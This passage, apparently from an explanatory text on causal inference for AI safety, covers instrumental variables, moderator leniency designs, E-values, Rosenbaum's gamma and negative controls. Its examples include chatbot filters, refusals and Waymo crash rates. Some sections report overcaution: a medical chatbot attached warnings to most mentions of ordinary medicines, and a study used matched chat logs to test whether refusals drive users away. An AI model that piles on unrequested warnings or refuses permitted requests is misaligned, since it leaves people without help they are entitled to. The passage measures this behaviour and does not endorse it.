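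A simple comparison of unprompted users would have suggested the opposite, that the filter more than doubles the risk. Those with the filter had 4 events per 1,000 people (40 per 10,000), while those without it had 16 among 9,000 (about 18 per 10,000).

The people in the middle row are called compliers, and the −10 applies only to them. Nobody in the bottom row used the filter in either group, so the experiment can't show how the filter would affect them. If it prevented the same 40% of their harm, it would prevent about 6 events per 10,000. But if they avoid the filter because they want the material it blocks, they might switch to another chatbot if it became compulsory, and the filter might prevent nothing. A company that wants to make the filter compulsory therefore needs more than the Wald estimate. If it only wants to show everyone the prompt, it can use the plain difference of 2 per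 10,000 and doesn't need an instrumental variable.

Angrist and Imbens (1995) showed in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects* that a valid instrument doesn't identify any meaningful average effect without monotonicity or a similar condition. Suppose the prompt persuades 25% of users to switch the filter on, but reminds another 5% that they have it, and they switch it off. Use still rises from 10% to 30%. If the filter prevents 10 events per 10,000 among the people who switch it on and 70 among those who switch it off, the prompt changes harm by −2.5 + 3.5 = +1 per 10,000. The Wald estimate is +1 / 0.2 = +5, so the filter appears to cause harm even though it protects both groups.

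### A chatbot in a Chinese hospital

In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used a random offer as an instrument in a real deployment. A hospital in Sichuan gave a random half of the patients booking with certain doctors a link to a medical chatbot and a message encouraging them to use it before their visit. These patients used it before 998 of 5,828 visits, or 17.1%. Younger patients, men, people with jobs and first-time visitors were the most likely to try it.

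The offer reduced the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from a little under 90%. Dividing by the uptake gives the effect of using the chatbot:

−4.6 / 0.171 ≈ −27 percentage points

By the same calculation, using the chatbot made a diagnostic test 16 points more likely. Patients without the link couldn't use this chatbot, so the offer can't have discouraged anyone from using it, and monotonicity holds by design. Chen and colleagues also randomised which doctors had any patients with access. Patients without the chatbot got similar care from both sets of doctors, which suggests that doctors didn't change how they treated their other patients.

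The exclusion restriction is less secure. The encouraging message went to all the patients with a link, most of whom never opened the chatbot. If the message made them think harder about their symptoms or ask more questions, it could have affected prescribing directly. Dividing by 0.171 multiplies this effect by nearly six, so a direct effect of 1 point would account for about 6 of the 27 points.

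The chatbot's safety training is a plausible reason for the result. The chatbot attached warnings to about 70% of its mentions of ordinary medicines and 88% of its mentions of antibiotics, but recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. But the offer changed whether patients used the chatbot, so the 27 points include the effect of everything it told them. The hospital would have had to randomise patients between two versions of the chatbot to isolate the effect of its safety training. Chen and colleagues also can't say whether the missing prescriptions were unnecessary.

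### Why a random instrument isn't enough

Being random and changing the treatment is "not sufficient" to make something a good instrument, warns Goldsmith-Pinkham (2023) in the lecture slides *Canonical Research Designs IV*. Randomising the prompt ensures that the two groups start out alike, but the prompt can still affect them in ways that don't involve the filter. If it mentions the dangers of relying on a chatbot in a crisis, some people may become more careful without changing their filter setting. If that alone prevents 1 event per 10,000 users, the filter's effect among compliers is −5, not −10.

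The way an analyst defines the treatment can also break the exclusion restriction. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026) tested software that recommends where in Switzerland to settle refugees. Random assignment raised the chance that refugees went to the recommended canton by about 88 percentage points, an extremely strong effect. But some refugees would have missed the recommended canton under either assignment, yet gone to a different place under each, which could have affected their chances of finding work. An analyst who records only whether refugees reached the recommended canton would count this group as unaffected by the assignment.

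The same thing would happen with a filter that has three settings. Suppose the prompt moves 20% of users from "off" to "strict", which prevents 10 events per 10,000 among them, and another 20% from "off" to "standard", which prevents 5. Events fall by 3 per 10,000 overall. An analyst who counts only the strict setting as treatment will calculate its effect as −3 / 0.2 = −15 per 10,000 instead of −10, because the estimate includes the events prevented by the standard setting.

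### Random routing and busy servers

Many AI services send different requests to different models. If the model is chosen at random and one model refuses more often, the choice might seem usable as an instrument for refusals.

For routing to provide a trustworthy instrument, a company would have to send some requests to a model at random. Ordinary routing logs are not enough, because the router usually chooses a model based on the request. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) describes how this confounds the outcomes in the logs. OpenAI's system, for example, moves sensitive conversations to a more careful model.

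Models differ in more than how often they refuse. Suppose a strict model refuses 30% of risky requests and a permissive one refuses 10%. Of the users who make these requests, 1.5% later come to harm with the strict model and 1.8% with the permissive one. The Wald estimate divides the difference in harm (−0.3 percentage points) by the difference in refusal rates (0.2), so a refusal seems to reduce the risk by 1.5 percentage points. But the strict model may also be more capable, or have a calmer style, and give better answers when it doesn't refuse. If that explains 0.2 of the 0.3 points, refusals reduce the risk by only 0.5 percentage points.

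Routing can easily violate monotonicity too. One model may refuse sensitive requests more often than another but ordinary requests less often, like Models C and A in the earlier comparison of refusal rates. Switching between them then causes some refusals and prevents others. On a mix of requests where the two models refuse equally often overall, the Wald estimate would require dividing by zero.

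Random routing does reliably answer the simpler question of how the choice of model affects harm. To learn about refusals, a company could randomly route requests between two copies of the same model that differ only in how readily a separate filter blocks them. If the filter scores requests the same way for both copies but has a lower blocking threshold for one, that copy blocks everything the other does and more, so monotonicity holds.

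Server load is a weaker candidate. Suppose a company skips a slow safety check when its servers are busy. Load then affects who gets the check, but it also depends on the time of day, and people who use a chatbot at three in the morning may differ from those who use it at noon. Comparing busy and quiet moments within the same hour of the week would help. But busy servers also reply slowly, which could drive some users away before any harm occurs. And if the company uses the same check to count harmful conversations, it will record less harm whenever the check is off. A sudden fault that disables the check without slowing anything down would be a much better instrument, as long as the company still records harm some other way.

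Changes in access to AI tools may provide other instruments. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) studied programmers who adopted Claude Code. It found no effect when it assigned them false adoption dates a year early, and controlling for their earlier work didn't change its estimates. Neither check rules out that programmers adopt the tool when they begin a different kind of project. The paper suggests that regional launches of the free tier, price changes or eligibility cut-offs could settle whether this explains the results. A price cut would need careful analysis, though, because existing customers may also use the tool more.

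### Strict and lenient reviewers

When a case goes to whichever reviewer is next in line, chance determines whether a person gets a strict reviewer or a lenient one. Researchers have used the reviewer's strictness as an instrument for the decision in studies of judges, patent examiners and doctors. An AI company could do the same with the staff who decide whether to ban a flagged account.

Gross and Baron (2021), in *Temporary Stays and Persistent Gains*, used it to study whether foster care protects children. In Michigan, local offices assign most reports of child abuse or neglect to investigators in rotation, and the investigators have wide discretion over whether to remove a child from home. The study covers 242,233 investigations of schoolchildren between 2008 and 2016. Gross and Baron measured each investigator's strictness as the share of the investigator's other cases that led to foster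 care, which averaged about 3%. Compared with others in the same area, an investigator at the 10th percentile removed children 2.1 percentage points less often, and one at the 90th percentile 2.4 points more often.

In a regression that adjusted for many characteristics, foster care appeared to make almost no difference to an index of children's well-being. The instrumental-variable estimate was an improvement of 0.39 standard deviations. Foster care reduced the chance of a later allegation of abuse or neglect by 13.2 percentage points, from 25.5%. The two methods probably gave different results because investigators removed the children in the worst danger, and the records didn't capture all of that danger.

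Later allegations depend on reporting as well as abuse. For example, teachers might stop reporting minor bruises on a child who has been in care. If so, confirmed abuse should have fallen proportionally less than allegations, but it fell by 56% and allegations fell by 52%. This is reassuring, but not conclusive. Gross and Baron also tested directly whether foster care changed the share of later investigations that confirmed abuse. They estimated that it lowered the share by 14 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 24 points.

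Only 5% of the children were compliers, whose placement depended on which investigator they happened to get. The results don't apply to children in such obvious danger that every investigator would remove them, or to children no investigator would remove. They may not apply in other places either. Joseph Doyle had earlier used the same design in Illinois and found that foster care harmed children. Gross and Baron think the main reason is that children in Illinois stayed in care longer than in any other state and changed homes unusually often.

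Several details of the Michigan study would matter to an AI company:

- Michigan's offices tend to give sexual abuse cases to experienced investigators and repeat reports to the original one, so Gross and Baron left both out. A company that sends its most alarming accounts to specialists would have to do the same.
- Investigators also decide whether to refer families to services such as counselling. Gross and Baron built separate instruments for those decisions and found that the effect of removal barely changed. Moderators who ban more accounts may also send more warnings, which would need similar treatment.
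- Some other foster care studies included only cases in which the investigator confirmed the allegation. Strict and lenient investigators may confirm different kinds of cases, so this selection can undo the random assignment. When Gross and Baron restricted their own data in this way, the estimated benefits became much smaller. A company should keep every flagged account in the analysis, including those the moderator cleared.

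A strict moderator may also record more harm. Suppose strict moderators restrict 60% of flagged accounts and lenient ones restrict 40%. Suppose also that the restrictions have no effect, and 10% of the accounts in each group later cause harm. If the same moderators check the accounts again, and the strict ones notice 80% of the harm while the lenient ones notice 60%, the company will record harm on 8% of the strict moderators' accounts and 6% of the lenient moderators' accounts. The Wald estimate divides this difference of 2 percentage points by the 0.2 difference in restriction rates, so restricting an account appears to raise the risk of harm by 10 percentage points. The company can avoid this by having other people do the second check, without telling them who handled each account first.

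Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used a closely related method to study content moderation on Facebook. They divided the jump in later violations by the jump in deletions, which gives a Wald estimate with crossing the deletion threshold as the instrument.

### Weak instruments

An instrument is weak if it barely changes who gets the treatment. The prompt in the original example is fairly strong, but detecting the drop from 20 to 18 events per 10,000 with 80% power would still take about 740,000 users in each group. If the company could assign the filter directly to people like the compliers, about 31,000 in each group would be enough.

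If the prompt raised use by only 1 percentage point, the test would need more than 300 million users in each group. Small violations of the exclusion restriction would also bias the estimate far more. If the prompt's wording directly prevented 0.1 events per 10,000, it would add 0.5 to the apparent benefit per 10,000 when use rises by 20 points, but 10 when use rises by 1 point.

Researchers usually judge an instrument's strength by the first-stage F statistic, which measures how clearly the instrument predicts the treatment. A popular rule is that F should exceed 10, but this doesn't guarantee a precise estimate. With 740,000 users in each group, a 1-point rise in use would give an F of about 390, yet the margin of error on the filter's effect would be about 144 events per 10,000 either way.

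The rule is about bias, which is a particular problem in studies with many reviewers. In the standard method, two-stage least squares, the analyst predicts the decision in each case from the reviewer's average and then relates outcomes to those predictions. If a moderator has handled only five cases, each decision makes up a fifth of that moderator's average. The prediction then partly reflects how serious the case was, which is the confounding the instrument was supposed to remove. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2025), in *Leniency Designs*, give a rough formula:

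bias of the instrumental-variable estimate ≈ bias of the simple comparison / expected F

If the simple comparison is wrong by 12 points and the expected F is 4, the estimate will be wrong by about 3.

The remedy is to leave each case out when measuring its reviewer's strictness, as Gross and Baron did. This can create a new bias if the analysis also adjusts for many groups, such as the thousands of local rotations in Michigan. Kolesár developed a version of the calculation that avoids this bias, and Gross and Baron still found large benefits when they used it. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues applied Kolesár's version to 32,514 patent applications by American startups. The standard method gave estimates between those of the simple comparison and Kolesár's version. Its standard errors were only a quarter to a third as large as those from Kolesár's version, which an analyst could easily have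 mistaken for greater precision.

### What the checks can catch

Analysts can measure directly whether an instrument changes the treatment. To check whether the instrument is as good as random, they can test whether it is related to characteristics that people had beforehand. In the patent data, seven of eight such characteristics showed no significant relationship with the examiner's strictness. That makes it less likely that the patent office matched certain applications to certain examiners, but it can't rule out differences in something nobody recorded.

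Monotonicity is harder to check with reviewers, because two people rarely decide the same case. A moderator who is strict about hacking but relaxed about self-harm would violate it, and so would a careless one. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a finding that differences in skill explain about 40% of the variation in how readily radiologists make a diagnosis. Some violations are tolerable, as long as each case is more likely to get the treatment from generally strict reviewers than from lenient ones. A rare direct test is possible in courts where several judges vote on the same case, and the disagreements there were common but not serious enough to bias the results much.

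The data can sometimes show that a condition has failed. In the filter example, unprompted users without the filter had 16 harmful events and prompted users without it had 11, so the compliers accounted for the difference of 5. If prompted users without the filter had had 17 events, the compliers would have had −1, which is impossible. With enough data to rule out chance, such a result would show that at least one condition had failed, but not which one. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues warn that a test of this kind will probably detect only gross violations.

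No test can establish the exclusion restriction in general, but analysts can look for specific ways it might fail. Patent examiners may differ in how long they take as well as in how much they approve. Judges who convict more often may also impose longer sentences. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) deals with this problem by relaxing the usual assumptions. A chatbot company could check whether its prompt changed how often people used the service or which other settings they chose.

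The company could also show the prompt to a random half of users on an older version of the app that doesn't have the filter, with a note that the filter is coming soon. Harm should stay the same in that group. If it falls, the prompt is affecting harm directly, and the company shouldn't credit the filter with the whole reduction seen in other users.

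## How much hidden confounding would overturn a result?

The amount of hidden confounding needed to overturn a result depends mainly on the size of the effect. A single hidden factor would have to be unusually strong to explain away the IIHS finding that Waymo's driverless cars crash 68% less often than human drivers, but a fairly ordinary one would be enough to explain away the 35% reduction in San Francisco.

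Any safety claim that doesn't rest on randomisation should come with a sensitivity analysis, a calculation of how strong an unmeasured distortion would have to be to overturn the result. A confidence interval doesn't provide this, because it accounts only for chance. The interval for Waymo's advantage runs from 60% to 75%. With ten times as many miles and crashes, it would narrow to about 66% to 71%. But if Waymo's cars had driven in easier conditions, the extra data would make the estimate look more certain without correcting the bias.

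### The E-value

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, introduced a simple measure called the E-value. It is the smallest association that a hidden factor would need with both the treatment and the outcome to account for the whole result, beyond whatever the analyst has already adjusted for. For a risk or rate ratio RR above 1,

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

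If the ratio is below 1, the analyst inverts it first. Waymo's crash rate is 0.32 times the human rate, so the human rate is about 3.17 times Waymo's (calculated before rounding), and the E-value is 3.17 + √(3.17 × 2.17) ≈ 5.8. VanderWeele and Ding recommend also calculating an E-value for the end of the confidence interval closer to 1. IIHS gives no interval for San Francisco, so the last row below uses a rough one based on Waymo's 25 crashes there.

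| | Rate ratio | Inverted | E-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four cities, estimate | 0.32 | 3.17 | 5.8 |
| All four cities, confidence limit | 0.40 | 2.50 | 4.4 |
| San Francisco, estimate | 0.65 | 1.54 | 2.4 |
| San Francisco, confidence limit | 0.96 | 1.04 | 1.25 |

If the hidden factor were heavy traffic, it would have to multiply the crash rate by 5.8 and be 5.8 times as common in human drivers' miles as in Waymo's to explain the overall result. In San Francisco, 2.4 for both numbers could be enough, and 1.25 for both could make the result indistinguishable from chance.

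The two associations don't have to be equal. If a factor multiplies the crash rate by a and is b times as common in human miles, the largest false ratio it can produce is

a × b / (a + b − 1)

A factor that quadruples the crash rate would therefore have to be more than 11 times as common in human miles to produce the ratio of 3.17. A factor that triples the crash rate couldn't produce that ratio, however much more common it was in human miles.

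Even a confounder as strong as the E-value might not explain the whole result. If heavy traffic multiplied crash risk by 5.8 and was 5.8 times as common in human miles as in Waymo's, it would produce a ratio of 3.17 only when all human miles and 17% of Waymo's were in heavy traffic. With shares of 58% and 10%, heavy traffic alone would make Waymo appear 61% safer, less than the observed 68%.

Whether 5.8 is large depends on what else affects crashes. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, advise comparing the E-value with the associations of known factors. As a rough comparison, manually driven Teslas had 2.2 times as many major collisions per mile on local roads as on main through roads, according to Tesla's figures. A factor of that strength couldn't explain the overall result by itself, but it could explain the San Francisco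 result if the riskier roads were about 2.8 times as common in human miles as in Waymo miles. However, those roads were probably more common in Waymo miles there, because Waymo drove mostly in the city.

A result can be very unlikely to arise by chance and still be sensitive to hidden confounding. VanderWeele and Ding compare two studies of breastfeeding. One linked breastfeeding to a 20% lower risk of childhood leukaemia, with a p-value below 0.001, and the other to half the odds of ovarian cancer in the mother, with a p-value of 0.006. The leukaemia result is stronger evidence of an association, but its E-value is only 1.8, compared with 3.4 for ovarian cancer.

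### Several modest faults at once

Researchers rarely use E-values to cast doubt on their own work. *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* (Blum, Tan and Ioannidis, 2020) found 87 papers that reported them, and only 14 of those concluded that confounding probably threatened any of their main conclusions. The E-values in those 14 overlapped with those in the more confident papers. Blum and colleagues worry that a number so easy to calculate will replace careful thought about what the confounders might be. Only 39% of the 87 papers named a specific confounder, and 38% gave an E-value for the estimate but not for the confidence interval. VanderWeele and Mathur accept that misuse is common, but point out that three-quarters of comparable papers without E-values didn't discuss unmeasured confounding at all.

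A more basic limitation is that a large E-value offers little reassurance when there are several hidden confounders. VanderWeele and Mathur say that with three or four important ones, the data probably can't support a reasonable estimate.

The Waymo comparison has at least two confounders. Human drivers' cars are older on average, and Waymo's cars may have been less exposed to dangerous traffic, judging by how rarely other drivers rear-ended them. The table combines the earlier corrections for these two factors and also shows milder versions of those corrections.

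| Waymo's crash rate against the human rate | Same traffic | Waymo's miles 20% less exposed | Waymo's miles 40% less exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction for car age | 68% lower | 61% lower | 47% lower |
| New cars would cut human crashes by a quarter | 58% lower | 47% lower | 30% lower |
| New cars would cut human crashes by half | 37% lower | 21% lower | 5% higher |

Neither correction alone comes close to erasing Waymo's advantage, but the most pessimistic versions of both together do. That combination is unlikely, because many people already drive newer cars, so replacing the rest would probably cut the average crash rate by less than half, and because smooth driving may be part of the reason Waymo's cars get hit less. The middle of the table, a reduction of roughly half, seems a reasonable cautious estimate.

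Epidemiologists call this kind of calculation quantitative bias analysis. A fuller version would repeat the calculation thousands of times, drawing each correction at random from a plausible range, and report the spread of results. Somebody still has to choose the ranges, and the result can't be more reliable than those choices.

The E-value also does not account for errors in measurement and selection, such as comparing every bump Waymo reported with only the crashes by human drivers that were reported to the police.

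### Matched pairs and Rosenbaum's gamma

Kireyev's RAW study, which used chat logs to estimate whether refusals drive users away, relies on a different measure, Rosenbaum's gamma (Γ). In a well-matched pair of conversations, one refused and one answered, each should have been equally likely to get the refusal. Γ measures how far a hidden difference could shift those odds. At Γ = 1, each conversation had a 50% chance of being the one refused. At Γ = 3, that chance could be as low as 25% for one and as high as 75% for the other.

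Suppose that in 100 pairs exactly one of the two users continued, and in 70 of those pairs it was the user who got an answer. If refusals had no effect and there was no hidden confounding, 70 or more such pairs would occur less than once in 10,000 times. But if refusals had no effect and a hidden factor multiplied the odds by 1.6, the user who continued could have a 62% chance of being the one who got an answer, instead of 50%, and 70 or more such pairs would occur about 5% of the time. The result would no longer be statistically significant, so its gamma is 1.6.

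Kireyev regards a gamma of 3 or more as strong and one below 1.5 as only suggestive. Of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with reasonably precise estimates, six reach 3 in at least one of two matched analyses. One analysis paired requests with similar wording and similar risk scores, and the other paired them by risk score alone.

| Model | Matched on | Gamma | Matched estimate (points) | Main estimate (points) |
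|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Wording and risk | 6.34 | −30.6 | −17.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | Wording and risk | 3.31 | −11.9 | −13.4 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary traffic | Wording and risk | 3.21 | −8.0 | −7.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, ordinary traffic | Risk only | 4.94 | −13.1 | −1.0 |
| Vicuna-33b | Risk only | 4.22 | −32.8 | −11.9 |
| Koala-13b | Risk only | 3.13 | −16.0 | −3.1 |

The last three rows deserve little weight. Matching on risk alone can pair requests that have nothing else in common, such as one for code to "destroy world" and an exam question about a facial nerve. Kireyev acknowledges that this tends to exaggerate the harm done by refusals. The 4.94 for GPT-4o-mini means only a strong hidden factor could overturn the estimate of −13.1, but the better method reduces that estimate to −1.0, which is indistinguishable from zero.

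The first three rows are more convincing, though a Γ of 3 isn't hard to reach with text. If the model refuses one wording 80% of the time and a similar one 50% of the time, the odds of refusal are 4 to 1 and 1 to 1, so Γ is 4. To overturn the result, however, the difference in wording would also have to predict almost perfectly which users leave. The test also treats the pairs as independent, although the same person often supplied many of them.

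Gamma doesn't cover labelling mistakes, so Kireyev checked those separately. An AI judge decided which replies were refusals, and it may have mislabelled some partial answers. Suppose 20% of users continued after a "refusal", compared with an expected 30% had the model answered. If a third of those refusals were really answers, and none of the users who got them continued, the true rate after a refusal would be 20 / (2/3) = 30%, and there would be no effect. For the seven significant results, between 24% and 51% of refusals would have to be mislabelled in this way to remove the effect, at least twice the rate at which a second AI judge disagreed with the refusal labels. When Kireyev changed the labels and reran the analysis for two of the models, the effect disappeared at lower shares, 24.5% instead of 28.9% and 17.6% instead of 31.5%, but both were still at least twice the observed disagreement.

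### Bounds when nobody knows the reporting probability

Suppose reports of harm from a chatbot double in a year, and the company believes that the reporting probability either stayed the same or rose to as much as 2.5 times its old level. The probability was therefore multiplied by something between 1 and 2.5. Dividing the doubling by each end gives the change in the total number of harmful events:

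2 / 2.5 = 0.8 and 2 / 1 = 2

Harm may have fallen by a fifth, doubled, or changed by any amount in between. (If the probability had risen *by* 2.5 times its old level, rather than *to* 2.5 times, it would be 3.5 times as high, and the lower end would be 0.57 instead of 0.8.) If use grew by half over the year, the harm *rate* changed by a factor between 0.53 and 1.33.

Economists call this approach partial identification. The analyst reports the whole range of values that the data and a stated assumption allow, instead of a single value. People who disagree about reporting can put in their own limits and see whether the conclusion changes.

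An audit can measure what share of harmful events were reported each year, instead of assuming it. Reviewers look for harmful events in a random sample of each year's conversations, then check how many of those events were reported.

| Harmful events found in each year | Already reported, first and second year | Multiplier for the reporting probability | Change in total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | Unknown | 1 to 2.5 (assumed) | 0.8 to 2 |
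| 100 | 20 and 30 | 0.92 to 2.46 | 0.81 to 2.18 |
| 1,000 | 200 and 300 | 1.28 to 1.75 | 1.14 to 1.56 |

The smaller audit is hardly better than the guess, while the larger one shows that harm increased. The ranges in the last two rows are 95% confidence intervals for the reporting probability, so reviewing more conversations would narrow them further, but this can take a lot of work. If 40 conversations per million are harmful, finding 1,000 harmful ones by purely random sampling would mean reading about 25 million conversations.

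In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) propose similar bounds for incident databases. They split the expected loss from an AI system into the chance that it fails, the chance that a failure causes harm at a given level of automation, and the severity of the harm. They want to estimate how much the second probability rises with automation. Because highly visible incidents are over-represented in the databases, Srivastava and Sah suggest using bounds developed by the economist Charles Manski, which widen as the share of unreported incidents grows. They would add an E-value to deal with confounding.

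They don't calculate either one, but an invented example suggests how wide the bounds could be. Suppose a database records 30 harmful events per 1,000 fully automated systems and 10 per 1,000 systems in which a person approves each action. If up to half of each group's events are missing, the true numbers are 30 to 60 and 10 to 20, so fully automated systems have 1.5 to 6 times as many harmful events. If more than two-thirds could be missing, the data no longer show which group is worse. AI incident databases probably miss far more than that, so the bounds will be useless unless the analyst can also put a limit on how much reporting could differ between the groups. Srivastava and Sah recommend getting audit data from companies, including records of failures caught in time and counts of all systems in use.

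### Outcomes that shouldn't move

A negative control outcome is one that the treatment can't affect but that is subject to the same biases as the outcome of interest. In the earlier example of a self-harm filter, fraud is a negative control outcome.

*Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* gives an example from a study of COVID-19 vaccines in American veterans. The vaccines aren't thought to affect infections in the first ten days. If vaccinated people had fewer infections during those days, the two groups must have differed in some other way. Perhaps vaccinated people were more cautious.

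Suppose a chatbot gets a new self-harm filter, and reports of harmful replies about self-harm then fall from 200 to 140, or 30%. Over the same period, reports of wrong advice about medicine doses, which the filter doesn't touch, fall from 400 to 300, or 25%. Users were probably reporting less of everything, or a model update improved both kinds of reply. If that shared cause reduced both kinds of report by the same proportion, the filter's effect is 0.70 / 0.75 = 0.93, a reduction of only 7%. Allowing for chance, the effect could be anything from a 28% reduction to a 21% increase.

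The negative control has to share the bias it is meant to detect. Reports about medicine doses are a reasonable choice if they come through the same form and the same staff review them. The company would learn little about changes in safety reporting from billing complaints that go to another department. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 184 medical papers, only 4.3% of which explained why their control should share the bias.

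Finding no association with a control outcome is weaker evidence about confounding than finding one. *Spotlight influenza*, a Finnish study of flu vaccination in elderly people, used hospital stays for respiratory infections outside the flu season as its control outcome. The researchers considered remaining confounding unlikely if the confidence interval for the adjusted ratio included 1. But an interval from 0.6 to 1.1 includes 1 and is still compatible with a false benefit of 40%.

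Two biases can also cancel each other out. Healthier people may be more inclined to get a flu vaccine, while doctors may urge patients who are already ill to get one. Remschmidt, Wichmann and Harder (2015), in *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias*, judged 19 of 23 flu vaccine studies to be at high risk of at least one of these biases, and three to be at high risk of both.

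A company that tracks many kinds of harm can use negative controls, which are outcomes a treatment can't influence, to widen its confidence intervals. Bots and colleagues describe a method that estimates the treatment's apparent effect on dozens of these outcomes, then uses the spread of the estimates to measure the typical bias. Suppose a self-harm filter appears to reduce harm by 15%, with a confidence interval from 10% to 20%. The company runs the same analysis on 50 kinds of harm that the filter can't affect. The apparent effects average zero, but have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points beyond what chance would produce. When the company includes that spread, the filter's interval runs from a 35% reduction to a 5% increase. The wider interval will cause the company to miss some real improvements, and it is accurate only if the 50 controls are biased in the same ways as the self-harm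 figures.
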